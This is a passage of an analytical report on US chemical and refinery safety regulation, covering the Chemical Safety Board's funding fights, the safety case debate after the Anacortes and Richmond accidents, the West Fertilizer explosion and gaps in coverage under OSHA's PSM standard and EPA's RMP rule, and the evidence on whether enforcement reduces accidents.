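The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which documented OSHA's shortage of inspectors, is itself small and under threat. President Trump's fiscal year 2026 budget, published in May 2025, proposed to close the board and fund only its shutdown, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). The administration argued that the board duplicated "substantial capabilities" at EPA and OSHA, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*.

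The two regulators also investigate accidents, so their work overlaps somewhat with the CSB's. But they mainly look for violations of their own rules, and neither is well placed to judge whether those rules or its own inspections were adequate. The CSB's 2007 report assessed the rules and inspections of both agencies.

Congress kept the Chemical Safety Board open by passing, with large majorities in both houses, a bill that gave it $14 million. Trump signed the bill in January 2026, although his White House had sought to eliminate the board in five budgets, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). The White House sought to eliminate it again in the next budget, and the board's *Budget Request FY 2027* consists of little more than a statement that the president proposes $0.

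On May 26, 2026, a chemical storage tank failed in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). An early House bill for 2027 would have cut the Chemical Safety Board's budget to $8 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*), but the version the committee approved in June kept it level (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*). By late August, Congress had not passed a full-year budget, and each house had approved its own stopgap bill to continue funding at the 2026 level into December.

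The board was still operating in October 2026, when it announced that Yenkin-Majestic had not acted on the recommendations it received after a fatal 2021 explosion at its resin plant in Columbus, Ohio. The company had not answered the board's letters, including one it received after pleading guilty to a federal criminal charge over the explosion, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026).

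The Chemical Safety Board is short of people as well as money. It had fewer than 50 employees in December 2025, and only two of its five seats were filled, which left it without a quorum. Both members' terms end in February 2027.

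## Would a safety case regime work better?

Under the PSM standard, OSHA has to prove that a refinery broke the rules, whereas in a safety case regime the company has to persuade the regulator, in a written argument, that its plant is safe enough. Britain and Australia regulate refineries this way, and Norway has a similar system for offshore oil. After a 2010 explosion at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and the Richmond fire of 2012, the CSB's staff urged California to adopt a safety case regime, but two of the board's three members wanted better evidence first.

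### How the regime works

Britain adopted the safety case regime for offshore installations after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. Operators must submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, and commit an offence if they operate without an accepted one. Refineries come under separate rules, in which the equivalent document is called a safety report. Those rules implement a European directive named after Seveso, the Italian town where a toxic release injured hundreds of people in 1976.

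The company describes its major hazards, the worst accident each could cause, and the equipment and procedures that control each hazard. It must then show that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British law, this means adopting a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The larger relief pipe in the earlier example costs $1 million and prevents $400,000 in expected losses. Under ALARP the company must install it, even at a loss, unless spending 2.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no fixed ratio, so the answer depends on judgment. It also depends on the $400,000 estimate, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten when the accident is rare.

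The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Response to Board questions regarding the effectiveness of safety case* (2014), which Board staff wrote after visiting Britain, reports that companies start with a calculation but that existing standards and good practice settle most cases. Inspectors can demand more than published practice requires. When a stricter standard appears, a company with older equipment has to show that it can control the risk without following the new standard.

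HSE specialists in subjects such as process safety and human factors assess the report separately, then meet to decide whether it has serious deficiencies. One lead inspector told the CSB's staff that he initially rejected almost every report. The inspector and the company then negotiate over what else the company could do, and British officials thought this negotiation was more valuable than the report itself.

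The report also helps HSE plan its inspections. Inspectors visit each refinery 10 to 15 times a year and check whether the company is doing what it described in the report. They can issue an improvement notice, which orders the company to correct a deficiency, or a prohibition notice, which shuts the process down. HSE's onshore inspectors issue three or four prohibition notices a year.

| | PSM standard | British rules for refineries |
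|---|---|---|
| Where the hazard analysis goes | It stays at the plant unless OSHA asks for it | To the regulator, as part of the safety report |
| Who judges its quality | The company, unless OSHA brings a case | The regulator's specialists |
| How far the company must reduce risk | No stated level | As low as reasonably practicable |
| Planned inspections | A selected unit, at refineries OSHA draws at random | 10 to 15 a year at every refinery |
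| Shutting down a dangerous process | OSHA needs a court order | Inspectors can order it themselves |

In the Toledo case, British rules would have put the burden of proof on BP. The company would have had to justify its own 7 percent limit for pressure loss and explain to an inspector why it could not do more about the nine vulnerable buildings.

However, a regulator that usually accepts published practice still depends on the committees that write it. At Anacortes, the published practice was wrong.

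### The Anacortes explosion

On April 2, 2010, a heat exchanger burst at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes. Hydrogen and naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, escaped at more than 500°F and caught fire. Seven employees died, more than in any other US refinery accident since Texas City.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger (Seven Fatalities)* (2014) traced the rupture to high temperature hydrogen attack. Hydrogen seeps into hot steel and reacts with its carbon to form methane, which cracks the steel from the inside. The damage can be microscopic and confined to small areas, so inspectors easily miss it. Steel with a high chromium content resists the attack far better, but the part that burst was carbon steel.

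Refineries used the Nelson curves, which API has published since 1970, to judge where carbon steel was safe. The curves plot temperature and hydrogen pressure limits for each kind of steel, based on failures that companies have reported. Experts hired by Tesoro concluded that the exchanger was within the safe limits, but they relied mainly on its design conditions because the company did not monitor the actual ones. The CSB's computer model suggested that the part that burst had operated within the limit for carbon steel, which meant that the limit was unreliable. A hotter section, lined with stainless steel, had probably exceeded the limit at times. If Tesoro had known this, its procedures would have required an inspection for hydrogen damage, though that inspection might have missed the cracks.

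The exchangers often leaked, and sometimes caught fire, when operators put them back into service after cleaning. The startup procedure called for one outside operator. That night a supervisor asked for five more, because past startups had often needed extra people to turn the heavy valves and deal with leaks.

In 1996, when Shell owned the Anacortes refinery, a hazard analysis team listed general safeguards against hydrogen attack without evaluating whether they would work. Tesoro's teams left that analysis unchanged in 2001 and 2006. The CSB found the same fault in Chevron's analysis at Richmond. The CSB wrote that the culture at Anacortes had required "proof of danger rather than proof of effective safety implementation". A safety case regime is meant to reverse this by requiring the company to show that its safeguards work.

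A safety case regime might not have prevented the Tesoro explosion. Tesoro could have cited the Nelson curve as accepted practice, and an inspector might well have agreed. But an inspector who asked for the actual temperatures would have discovered that nobody was measuring them at that exchanger. The argument for a safety case regime is stronger for Richmond, where Chevron would have had to explain why it was not reasonably practicable to replace a pipe that its own specialists wanted to replace. Even there, the regulator would have needed to know about the specialists' advice.

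### The vote to postpone

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* announced the staff's draft report in December 2013. Its case for change rested partly on the number of refinery accidents. The country's roughly 150 refineries were about 1 percent of the plants under EPA's RMP rule, but according to EPA figures cited by the Board, they had 234 reportable accidents between 2000 and 2010, compared with 218 in all of chemical manufacturing. These figures show that refineries needed attention, but not that a safety case regime would make them safer.

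The board met in Richmond on January 15, 2014, before more than 150 people. The city's mayor supported the proposal. API and the Western States Petroleum Association said that the existing system worked and could be improved, and that a new one would add "complexity and uncertainty", according to Richmond Confidential's *Chemical Safety Board moves to postpone vote on refinery recommendations* (2014). John Bresland, a former chair of the board, quoted the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "There is insufficient objective evidence that the safety case is superior."

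The United Steelworkers, the main refinery union, also had doubts, so the dispute was not simply between companies and their workers. The union told the board that "a great deal more work" was necessary before anyone could fully consider the model for California or the United States, the Center for Public Integrity reported.

Mark Griffon, a board member, moved to postpone the decision for 120 days so the staff could answer questions about how well the regime worked. Beth Rosenberg voted with him. She told residents that the current system was failing them, but said the board had not had time to investigate the downsides of the alternative. The chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, wanted to adopt the report in full but was outvoted two to one. Later that month, Griffon and Rosenberg complained to a congressman that the staff had "essentially cut and pasted" the same recommendation into the draft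 report on Anacortes.

### The staff's answer

The motion had asked for a panel of outside experts like the Baker Panel, but in their May 2014 response the staff declined to set one up. The Baker Panel had cost about $30 million, and federal rules make it slow to create an advisory committee. Instead, three staff members and Griffon spent 11 days in Britain talking to regulators, industry associations and workers. They came back impressed, especially by how openly these groups talked to each other. But many of the people they met helped run the system, so this was not the independent assessment the board had requested.

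The staff also collected figures on accidental releases of oil and gas:

| Figures | Trend | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's database of more than 4,000 offshore releases since 1992 | Falling | Companies report voluntarily |
| Figures from Britain's offshore industry association | Roughly halved in three years, then began rising | The association did not yet know why they were rising |
| Offshore leaks in Norway, 2007 to 2010 | Falling | Only a few years |
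| Serious process safety events at British refineries, 2010 to 2012 | Falling | Only seven refineries and two years |

None of these compares similar plants with and without a safety case. Britain's offshore regime dates from 1992, so it cannot easily explain a sharp fall in the offshore figures about two decades later, or the rise that followed under the same rules. The offshore figures are also weak evidence about refineries.

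The insurer Swiss Re found that refinery accidents in the United States caused three times the financial losses of those in a "European" group of countries. That group also included Japan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, so the gap does not measure the effect of European regulation.

Britain has also had a major accident much like the one at Texas City. In December 2005, a gasoline tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London because its level gauge had stuck and a separate high-level switch did not work. The vapor exploded and injured more than 40 people. HSE told the CSB's staff that it had since strongly emphasized inspections to check that companies were doing what they had written.

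### Safety cases as paperwork

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, but the people responsible missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that they had assumed an aircraft with decades of service must be safe and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

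This is another form of the "check the box" problem at Texas City. A company that can certify an outdated procedure can also write a persuasive safety case for a plant it does not understand. Some offshore safety cases run to more than 800 pages, which makes them hard for workers to use and makes errors easy for a busy regulator to miss.

The regime therefore needs many inspectors who can tell a good argument from a bad one. At the British rate, California's 14 refineries would require 140 to 210 inspections a year, far more than the state was making before the Richmond fire. The staff's own draft listed an under-resourced and poorly trained regulator among the main problems countries had faced when they changed systems.

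The two board members were right that the evidence for safety cases was thin, but the evidence for the PSM standard was no better. Major accidents are so rare that a board that waited for proof would probably never recommend a new system. Frequent inspections could explain much of whatever success Britain has had, and a regulator could copy those without requiring safety cases.

### What the board approved

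The board unanimously approved the Anacortes report on May 1, 2014, as Moure-Eraso (2014), in *Statement by CSB Chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso Commending Unanimous Board Approval*, announced. It asked Washington State to require refineries to reduce risks to ALARP and to have its regulator review their hazard analyses, but not to adopt a safety case regime. The Richmond report followed in November, also unanimously, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014). The text of its main recommendation to California appears in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of July 2021, and it differs from the version the staff proposed in May 2014:

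| Subject | Staff proposal, May 2014 | Approved text, November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A process safety report on all major hazards | A more comprehensive process hazard analysis |
| Level of risk | ALARP | "A goal of" ALARP "or similar" |
| Regulator's role | Review the report and require changes "prior to acceptance" | A "thorough review" of the analysis |
| Inspections | Preventive audits and inspections | The same |
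| New knowledge | Safety requirements that adapt without new rulemaking | Codes with adequate minimum requirements, and a system for prompting new ones |
| Workers | Elected representatives who can stop unsafe work | The same, though the employer can also resolve the problem |
| Public | A summary of the report, the hazard analyses and safety indicators | A summary of the hazard analysis, and safety indicators |

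The recommendation does not use the words "safety case". Trade coverage obscured the change, with Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* reporting that the board was repeating its call for a safety case regime.

The most important loss was the acceptance step. A regulator that must accept a document can refuse it and make the company do better, but one that can only review it has to find a violation before it can force a change, which is the problem OSHA had at Toledo.

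New Jersey had already gone part of the way toward a safety case regime. Since 2008 it has required about 90 plants to submit a review of inherently safer technology, such as less dangerous chemicals or designs. The plants must adopt each safer option or justify in writing why it isn't feasible. The CSB thought the rule focused too much on producing the report, because it set no target for risk.

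### What California and Washington adopted

California's first drafts of a new refinery rule went further than the final version. Engler (2015), a member of the CSB, objected in comments on a later draft that the state had removed most of the requirements to reduce risk "to the greatest extent feasible". An October 2014 draft had also let the regulator review a refinery's analysis of its hazard controls and order changes, which was close to the acceptance step. The state had deleted that provision by May 2015.

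Engler also objected that the state now required an analysis of hazard controls only for a "major change". In the CSB's view, neither the trailers at Texas City nor the steam equipment that Tesoro had installed near its leaking exchangers would have qualified as one.

The rule took effect on October 1, 2017, and covers only refineries. Refineries must review how their equipment can deteriorate, which would include the corrosion at Richmond and the hydrogen attack at Anacortes. They must consider the most effective kinds of hazard control, analyze whether their safeguards work, and assess their safety culture. They must also manage organizational changes, which the CSB had asked OSHA to require nationally after Texas City.

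In July 2021 the board closed its main recommendation as an "Acceptable Alternative Action". It acknowledged that the rule does not require refineries to send their hazard analyses to the regulator, or require the regulator to review them or carry out inspections. The board reasoned that the state can ask for the documents and inspect whenever it wants. This is a weak argument, because inspectors could already do both before the Richmond fire.

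Cal/OSHA's inspection plans were more ambitious than the rule. The agency intended to send a team of five to every refinery to check compliance with each section of the rule, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of May 2018. These are program quality verification (PQV) inspections, the comprehensive kind that OSHA had found too expensive to continue.

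Since 2019, a related California regulation has also required refineries to report safety indicators every year for the state to publish. These include overdue inspections of pipes and vessels, overdue corrections from hazard analyses, and temporary repairs that should already have been replaced. Outsiders can therefore see the kind of backlog that built up unnoticed at Texas City.

It is less clear what the state does with the figures. The CSB had recommended that the state identify poor performers and publish annual analyses. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2026) records that the board closed this recommendation as fully satisfied in March 2026. The explanation attached to the vote mentions the yearly public form and new audit checklists, but no analysis of trends or poor performers.

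Washington adopted its own refinery rule in December 2023, more than 13 years after the Anacortes explosion.

California's refineries have still had serious accidents under the 2017 rule, including fires at Martinez in February 2025 and at Chevron's El Segundo refinery that October. The state has too few refineries for these fires to show whether the rule has reduced the risk. The published indicators are better evidence, because overdue inspections and repairs are common enough to count every year.

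## Which plants did the rules leave out?

Audits, inspections and safety cases can only help at plants that the rules cover. Coverage under OSHA's PSM standard and EPA's RMP rule depends mainly on which chemicals a site holds and how much of each, and both rules make exceptions. The chemical that caused the 2013 explosion at a fertilizer building in West, Texas, was on neither agency's list.

### Lists, thresholds and exemptions

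OSHA lists toxic chemicals and reactive ones, which can release dangerous heat, gas or pressure when they break down or mix with something else. It doesn't list flammable gases and easily ignited liquids by name because the standard covers them as a class, in quantities of 10,000 pounds or more. EPA lists its flammable substances individually, with the same threshold.

Butane is a flammable gas that companies store as a liquid under pressure. The rules apply to a chemical plant that has at least 10,000 pounds of it, or roughly 2,000 gallons. They require a plant with 10,100 pounds in a tank to have a hazard analysis, written procedures, equipment inspections and the rest of the program, but require none of these at a plant with 9,900 pounds, where a leak would be almost as dangerous.

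OSHA applies the threshold to each process, and the definition of a process in the eCFR settles some less obvious cases:

| What the site holds | Does the PSM standard apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10,100 pounds of butane in one tank | Yes | Above the threshold |
| 9,900 pounds of butane in one tank | No | Below the threshold |
| Two butane tanks of 5,050 pounds each, joined by a pipe | Yes | Connected vessels count as one process |
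| The same two tanks, unconnected and far apart | Probably not | One release is unlikely to involve both |
| 10,100 pounds of propane, used only to heat the buildings | No | The standard exempts fuel for the workplace's own use |
| A million pounds of gasoline in an unpressurized tank | No | The standard exempts such tanks if the liquid stays below its boiling point without cooling |

A threshold gives companies a reason to keep less of a dangerous chemical on site, which usually makes an accident less severe. It also gives them a reason to split their stock between tanks or take smaller, more frequent deliveries, and each delivery is another chance for a leak. AI laws that apply only above a certain amount of computing power create a similar incentive to stay just below that amount.

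Refineries store a lot of crude oil and gasoline in unpressurized tanks, which the standard exempts. In 2001 hot work ignited vapor from a corroded tank at the Motiva refinery in Delaware City, Delaware. The next year the CSB asked OSHA to apply the standard to such tanks when they are connected to a process it already covers. OSHA promised to revise its enforcement directive but had not done so by late 2014, according to the CSB's *Modernize U.S. Process Safety Management Regulations*.

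The standard also exempts oil and gas drilling, remote sites where nobody normally works, and retail facilities. The retail exemption applied to the company in West.

### The explosion at West

The West Fertilizer Company sold fertilizer, seed and farm chemicals in a town of 2,800 people. On the evening of April 17, 2013, a fire broke out in its wooden fertilizer building. Volunteer firefighters responded, and the building exploded about 20 minutes after the fire was first reported. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and hospitals treated more than 260 people, according to the CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The explosion also damaged more than 150 off-site buildings, including a nursing home and three schools that would have been full of children a few hours earlier.

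The explosive was ammonium nitrate, a solid fertilizer that supplies oxygen to a fire and can detonate if it is hot and contaminated. The company had 40 to 60 tons of it in the building and another 100 tons in a railcar outside. About 30 tons of the fertilizer in the building exploded. The company kept it in plywood bins, next to a room full of seed and other things that burn, and the building had no sprinklers. The CSB thought that soot, molten asphalt from the roof and melted plastic had probably contaminated the pile. In January 2016 investigators still did not know whether bad wiring, a golf cart or an arsonist had started the fire.

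OSHA chose the reactive chemicals for its list by taking those that a fire safety association rated 3 or 4 for reactivity. Ammonium nitrate was rated 3, but OSHA left it off, apparently by mistake. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities". EPA left it out deliberately, because it decided in 1994 that it lacked a sound technical method for estimating how far the effects of an explosion of such chemicals would reach.

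The company also held 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that farmers use as fertilizer. That is more than three times OSHA's threshold, but the PSM standard did not apply because OSHA treated the company as a retailer. When OSHA issued the standard in 1992, it explained that retailers sell chemicals in small packages, and gave a gas station as an example. In later letters and an enforcement directive, OSHA exempted any site that earned more than half its income from sales to end users, including farmers who buy ammonia in bulk.

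Extending the PSM standard to the ammonia might not have prevented the explosion. The CSB argued that a hazard analysis of the ammonia tanks would probably have drawn attention to the ammonium nitrate building close by, but the company's record under EPA's rule makes this doubtful. That rule did cover the ammonia, and the company carried out the simpler hazard review it required. The company's 2011 plan identified toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards, but not fire or explosion.

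However, EPA's rule seems to have affected what people worried about. The board found that employees and firefighters knew more about the dangers of ammonia than about those of ammonium nitrate, and attributed the difference to the rule. Listing ammonium nitrate would therefore probably have done more good than ending the retail exemption.

### The rule that did apply

West Fertilizer was covered by a section of OSHA's 1971 explosives standard that applies to any site storing more than 1,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate. The section is mostly prescriptive, and it was weak. It allowed wooden bins if the company protected the wood from soaking up the fertilizer, and it required sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons in bags. But it prohibited keeping a seed room like West's next to the bin. The CSB found no evidence that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at an American site that complied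 with this section.

Few fertilizer dealers knew about OSHA's ammonium nitrate standard. In 1997 their trade association, The Fertilizer Institute, wrongly told EPA that the standard did not apply to sites with ammonium nitrate unless they also handled explosives. OSHA cited 19 sites under the standard between 1974 and 1999, about half of them in the explosives business. The Chemical Safety Board found no later citations until the explosion in West, Texas.

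OSHA had last inspected the West site in 1985, when it cited the company over ammonia, respirators and recordkeeping. After the explosion, OSHA issued 24 citations, nine of them for serious violations of the storage section. The company agreed to pay penalties without admitting the violations.

An earlier inspection might well have prevented the accident. The owners who bought the business in 2004 had promptly corrected problems regulators pointed out, including a lapsed filing under EPA's rule and a missing state air permit. An inspector who knew the storage section could have told them to move the seed. The accident was therefore as much a failure of inspection as of coverage.

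The threat of lawsuits could not make up for this gap in the rules. Insured losses came to about $230 million, but the company had only $1 million of insurance and filed for bankruptcy. BP, by contrast, was able to pay more than $1.6 billion to settle claims over Texas City. A small dealer cannot lose more than it has, so it has less financial reason to prevent an accident of this size.

### Executive Order 13650

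On August 1, 2013, less than four months after the explosion, President Obama signed Executive Order 13650 on the safety and security of chemical plants. The order set up a working group led by the heads of the Department of Homeland Security, EPA and the Department of Labor. The group had to improve coordination with state and local officials, help agencies share information, and develop options for modernizing the rules.

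An antiterrorism rule required the company to report its ammonium nitrate to the Department of Homeland Security. The company held up to 60 times the reporting threshold but never filed the form, so the department did not know about the stockpile until it exploded. By March 2014, 1,351 sites had reported ammonium nitrate under this rule, but nobody could tell from that figure how many others had failed to report.

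Later that August, the group issued its first product, an advisory on storing ammonium nitrate safely. In June 2014 it sent the president a report with its findings and an action plan. The group's options for changing the rules included the safety case model. OSHA asked for public comment on possible changes to its standards in December 2013, and EPA did the same for its rule in July 2014.

The CSB answered both requests, asking OSHA to cover oil and gas operations and both agencies to cover reactive chemicals. It had been asking for the change on reactive chemicals since 2002, when it published a study of 167 accidents involving them. Between then and 2008 it investigated five more, in which seven people died. A list of single substances works badly for this hazard, because two chemicals that are fairly safe apart can be dangerous together. The board suggested using other criteria, such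 as how much heat a reaction gives off. That would cover more of the danger, but companies would find it harder to tell whether the rule applied to them.

### The retail exemption in court

OSHA tried to narrow the retail exemption without changing the standard. In a memorandum of July 22, 2015, it withdrew the income test and limited the exemption to businesses that the government classifies as retail trade. Such businesses sell goods in small quantities to the general public, so most farm dealers with bulk ammonia would have lost the exemption.

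The Agricultural Retailers Association and The Fertilizer Institute sued. They argued that the memorandum was a new standard, not an interpretation of the old one, so OSHA should first have published a proposal and taken comments, as Dabbs (2016), in *Agriculture Industry Pushes to Vacate PSM Retail Revision*, reported. They also objected to the cost:

| Estimate | Cost per site | Cost for 3,800 farm retailers |
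|---|---|---|
| The two trade associations | $25,000 | $95 million |
| OSHA | $2,500 | $9.5 million |

The costs per site come from Falls Radio (2016), a local news outlet, and the number of retailers comes from the fertilizer industry. OSHA's figure of $2,500 looks too low, since it would pay for only a few days of an outside engineer's time, and a dealer would need a hazard analysis, written procedures, training and regular audits. Gallagher & Kennedy, the law firm that won the case, warned in *Ruling Prevents Adverse Economic Impact on Farmers and Consumers* (2016) that the change could have put more than 3,800 sites at risk of shutting down. That seems exaggerated even if each site had to spend $25,000.

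The argument for covering farm retailers is that a tank of ammonia is equally dangerous whoever buys the ammonia. The income test exempted a dealer who made 51 percent of its income from sales to farmers but not one who made 49 percent. OSHA's new reading was also closer to its 1992 position. Even by the industry's estimate, covering every farm retailer would have cost less than half of the insured losses at West, though this comparison is too favorable to OSHA because the memorandum would have covered ammonia and not the chemical that exploded there.

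On September 23, 2016, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., unanimously threw out the memorandum. It held that an OSHA action is a "standard" if it corrects a particular hazard rather than changing how the agency detects or punishes violations, according to Justia's *Agricultural Retailers Assoc. v. Dept. of Labor* (2016). OSHA therefore needed to go through formal rulemaking. The agency had agreed not to enforce the new reading until the end of that month, so the exemption never changed.

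The retailers had the better argument on procedure. Dealers had relied on the income test for more than 20 years, and OSHA wanted to bring thousands of them under the standard without hearing from them first. After the ruling, OSHA could still cover farm dealers, but only through formal rulemaking with public comment.

The decision also affected EPA's RMP rule. Sites subject to the PSM standard generally fall under Program 3 of that rule, so OSHA's memorandum would have moved many ammonia dealers up from Program 2. EPA had drafted its proposed amendments partly on the assumption that OSHA's reading would stand, according to Quarles & Brady's *Recent OSHA PSM Decision Places the EPA’s RMP Rule on Shaky Ground*.

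### What happened to the other repairs

OSHA had already started the slower process of fully revising the PSM standard. On May 5, 2016, while the retailers' case was pending, it began consulting small businesses, the first step in that process, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *28(j) Letter* (2016). Reed Smith's *OSHA PSM Rule Revisions Revived* reports that the work stalled when President Trump took office and that OSHA resumed it under his successor.

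OSHA moved the revision to its list of long-term actions in September 2025, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025), and it was still there in the July 2026 agenda. This means OSHA expects to take no new action on it within 12 months, according to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*. More than 13 years after the explosion, OSHA has not proposed a text, so the income test still determines which dealers are exempt.

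The CSB had given OSHA a choice between adding ammonium nitrate to the PSM list and strengthening the storage section, for example by banning wooden bins in new buildings and requiring sprinklers. The Agricultural Retailers Association had long supported the second option, according to the Texas Farm Bureau. The association argued that dealers like West Fertilizer make nothing on site and that the PSM standard would add cost without addressing the main causes of the accident, according to Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized*.

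This position is reasonable because an inspector can see a wooden bin or a missing sprinkler, whereas a small dealer's hazard analysis might be as incomplete as West's review of its ammonia. OSHA has apparently done neither, but in December 2014 it issued guidance to inspectors that explains the storage section and names the industries most likely to hold ammonium nitrate. The guidance still accepts wooden bins, which can burn, if they have a protective coating.

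EPA has not listed ammonium nitrate either, although it has amended its rule three times since the explosion. Its legal authority to do so is in dispute. The Clean Air Act defines an accidental release as an "unanticipated emission" into the air, and the retailers' association argued that this definition covers gases and liquids but not a solid like ammonium nitrate. The CSB replied that EPA had treated a blast wave as a release when it put high explosives on its first list in 1994. EPA removed them in 1998 to settle a lawsuit by explosives manufacturers.

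The board's historical argument for listing ammonium nitrate is strong, but its argument from the danger to the public is stronger. Of the 40 Texas sites storing ammonium nitrate fertilizer in October 2015, 48 percent were within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home. EPA's current proposal is unlikely to reduce this danger. EPA (2026) describes its aims as removing duplicate requirements and unnecessary burdens, and the proposal would also revise the RMP rule's definition of a retail facility.

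## Is there evidence that enforcement prevents accidents?

The evidence that process safety enforcement prevents accidents is mostly indirect. Serious refinery accidents are rare, agencies define them differently, and OSHA's campaign left almost no refineries uninspected to serve as a comparison. Economists have stronger evidence about ordinary workplace inspections, but it concerns falls and cuts far more than explosions.

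### How many accidents do refineries have?

OSHA justified the campaign with 36 fatal or catastrophic refinery releases between May 1992 and June 2007, which killed 52 workers and hospitalized 98. At that time, OSHA called an accident a catastrophe if it hospitalized at least three workers. The Richmond fire would not have counted, because its six injured employees had only minor injuries, although about 15,000 local people sought treatment.

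EPA's count of reportable refinery accidents, 234 from 2000 to 2010, uses a broader definition. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 125 "significant" refinery incidents in 2012 alone, using reports to the Department of Energy and the National Response Center, which takes reports of spills. The board considered an incident significant if it disrupted the national energy supply, caused serious injuries or attracted a lot of media attention. Seventeen were in California, including a release of 8,614 pounds of hydrogen sulfide at Richmond four days before the fire.

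API has published its own yearly figures since 2011. Its main measure is the "Tier 1" event. *Health & Safety*, published by the refiners' association AFPM, defines Tier 1 events as the most severe kind, with consequences such as deaths, injuries or major property damage. A large enough release can also qualify, even if it hurts nobody.

| Who counted | Period | What counts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
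| OSHA | May 1992 to June 2007 | A release that killed a worker or put three in the hospital | 2.4 |
| EPA | 2000 to 2010 | Deaths, injuries, significant damage or harm off site, from a listed chemical | 21 |
| API | 2011 to 2025 | Tier 1 events at refineries that answered its survey | 103 |
| CSB | 2012 | Incidents it considered significant | 125 |

The highest average is about 50 times the lowest, so a single trend line through these counts would mostly show changes in definition. For example, Barab told the Senate in June 2010 that refineries had had more than 20 major accidents with injuries or deaths in the previous five years, or about four a year. That is two-thirds higher than OSHA's earlier 2.4 a year, but it does not reliably show that accidents increased around the time the campaign began, because Barab's "major" accidents did not necessarily meet the earlier definition and the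 two periods overlap by two years.

### Did accidents fall after the campaign?

OSHA carried out the campaign's inspections between 2007 and 2011. The API series starts in 2011 and the figures in EPA's 2026 proposal start in 2014, so neither covers the years before the campaign. EPA's earlier count covers years on both sides of 2007, but it gives only one total for 11 years, so it can't be used to tell whether accidents became more or less frequent after the inspections began. OSHA's 2017 guide to the campaign's lessons describes common violations, not accident rates.

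According to API, the number of Tier 1 events fell from 165 in 2011 to 77 in 2025, even though more refineries were reporting. API warns that changes from one year to the next are unreliable because the events are rare, and it prefers a five-year average of the rate per hour worked. It reports that this average has fallen by 33 percent since 2012. However, the size of the fall depends heavily on the starting point:

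| Starting point | Fall in the Tier 1 rate by 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| Average of 2011 and 2012, which API uses | 33% |
| Average of 2011 to 2015, the first full five years | 26% |
| Average of 2012 to 2016 | 13% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from one bad year, 2011, when the campaign ended and API's published series began. Refineries may have become safer as they corrected what inspectors had found. They may also still have been learning how to classify events in 2011, when only 75 of them reported, compared with 92 in 2025. AFPM's statement that Tier 1 rates have halved in a decade also covers petrochemical plants, so it may not conflict with API's figures. API says the averages have plateaued in recent years.

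Event counts also don't measure how severe each event was. The 77 Tier 1 events in 2025 were the fewest in the series, but the fires at Martinez and El Segundo happened that year.

The national figures in EPA's 2026 proposal show a clearer decline, from 147 reportable accidents in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of registered plants fell by 7 percent over the same period, so accidents per plant fell by about 41 percent. Accidents in refining and chemical manufacturing together fell from 65 to 37, but EPA gives no separate series for refineries. EPA also describes the 147 and 81 as totals for all plants in one place and for Program 3 plants alone in another, which can both be right only if no other plant had a reportable accident in either year.

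EPA takes the decline as a sign that most plants already had successful prevention programs. It adds that 72 percent of the 662 refineries and chemical plants subject to the strictest safer-technology requirements of its 2024 rule had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023. That is weak evidence, because a plant with a poor program can easily go five years without an accident. The 662 plants had 184 accidents in those years, or 0.28 each on average. If all of them had been equally dangerous and accidents had happened at random, about 76 percent would have had none.

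Other figures show accidents increasing instead. Accidents reported to the Chemical Safety Board rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025, and those with injuries or deaths from 60 to 89, according to Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026). The analysis came from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a nonprofit that had sued to make the board collect these reports. The reporting system is only a few years old, so some of the increase may come from companies learning that they have to report. Its data overlap with EPA's series for only three years and include sites outside EPA's rule. The environmental group Coming Clean counts far more, at least 1,463 chemical incidents since January 2021, according to The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks* (2026).

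The dispute over these numbers dates back at least to EPA (2020), which answered a petition accusing the agency of undercounting accidents and overstating an earlier decline. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that EPA's latest data predate the main provisions of the 2024 rule. This is true but does not rebut EPA's argument that plants improved without those provisions. Jeff Ruch, PEER's senior counsel, made the better objection that EPA has no data showing that prevention plans caused the decline.

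### Could anyone have measured the campaign's effect?

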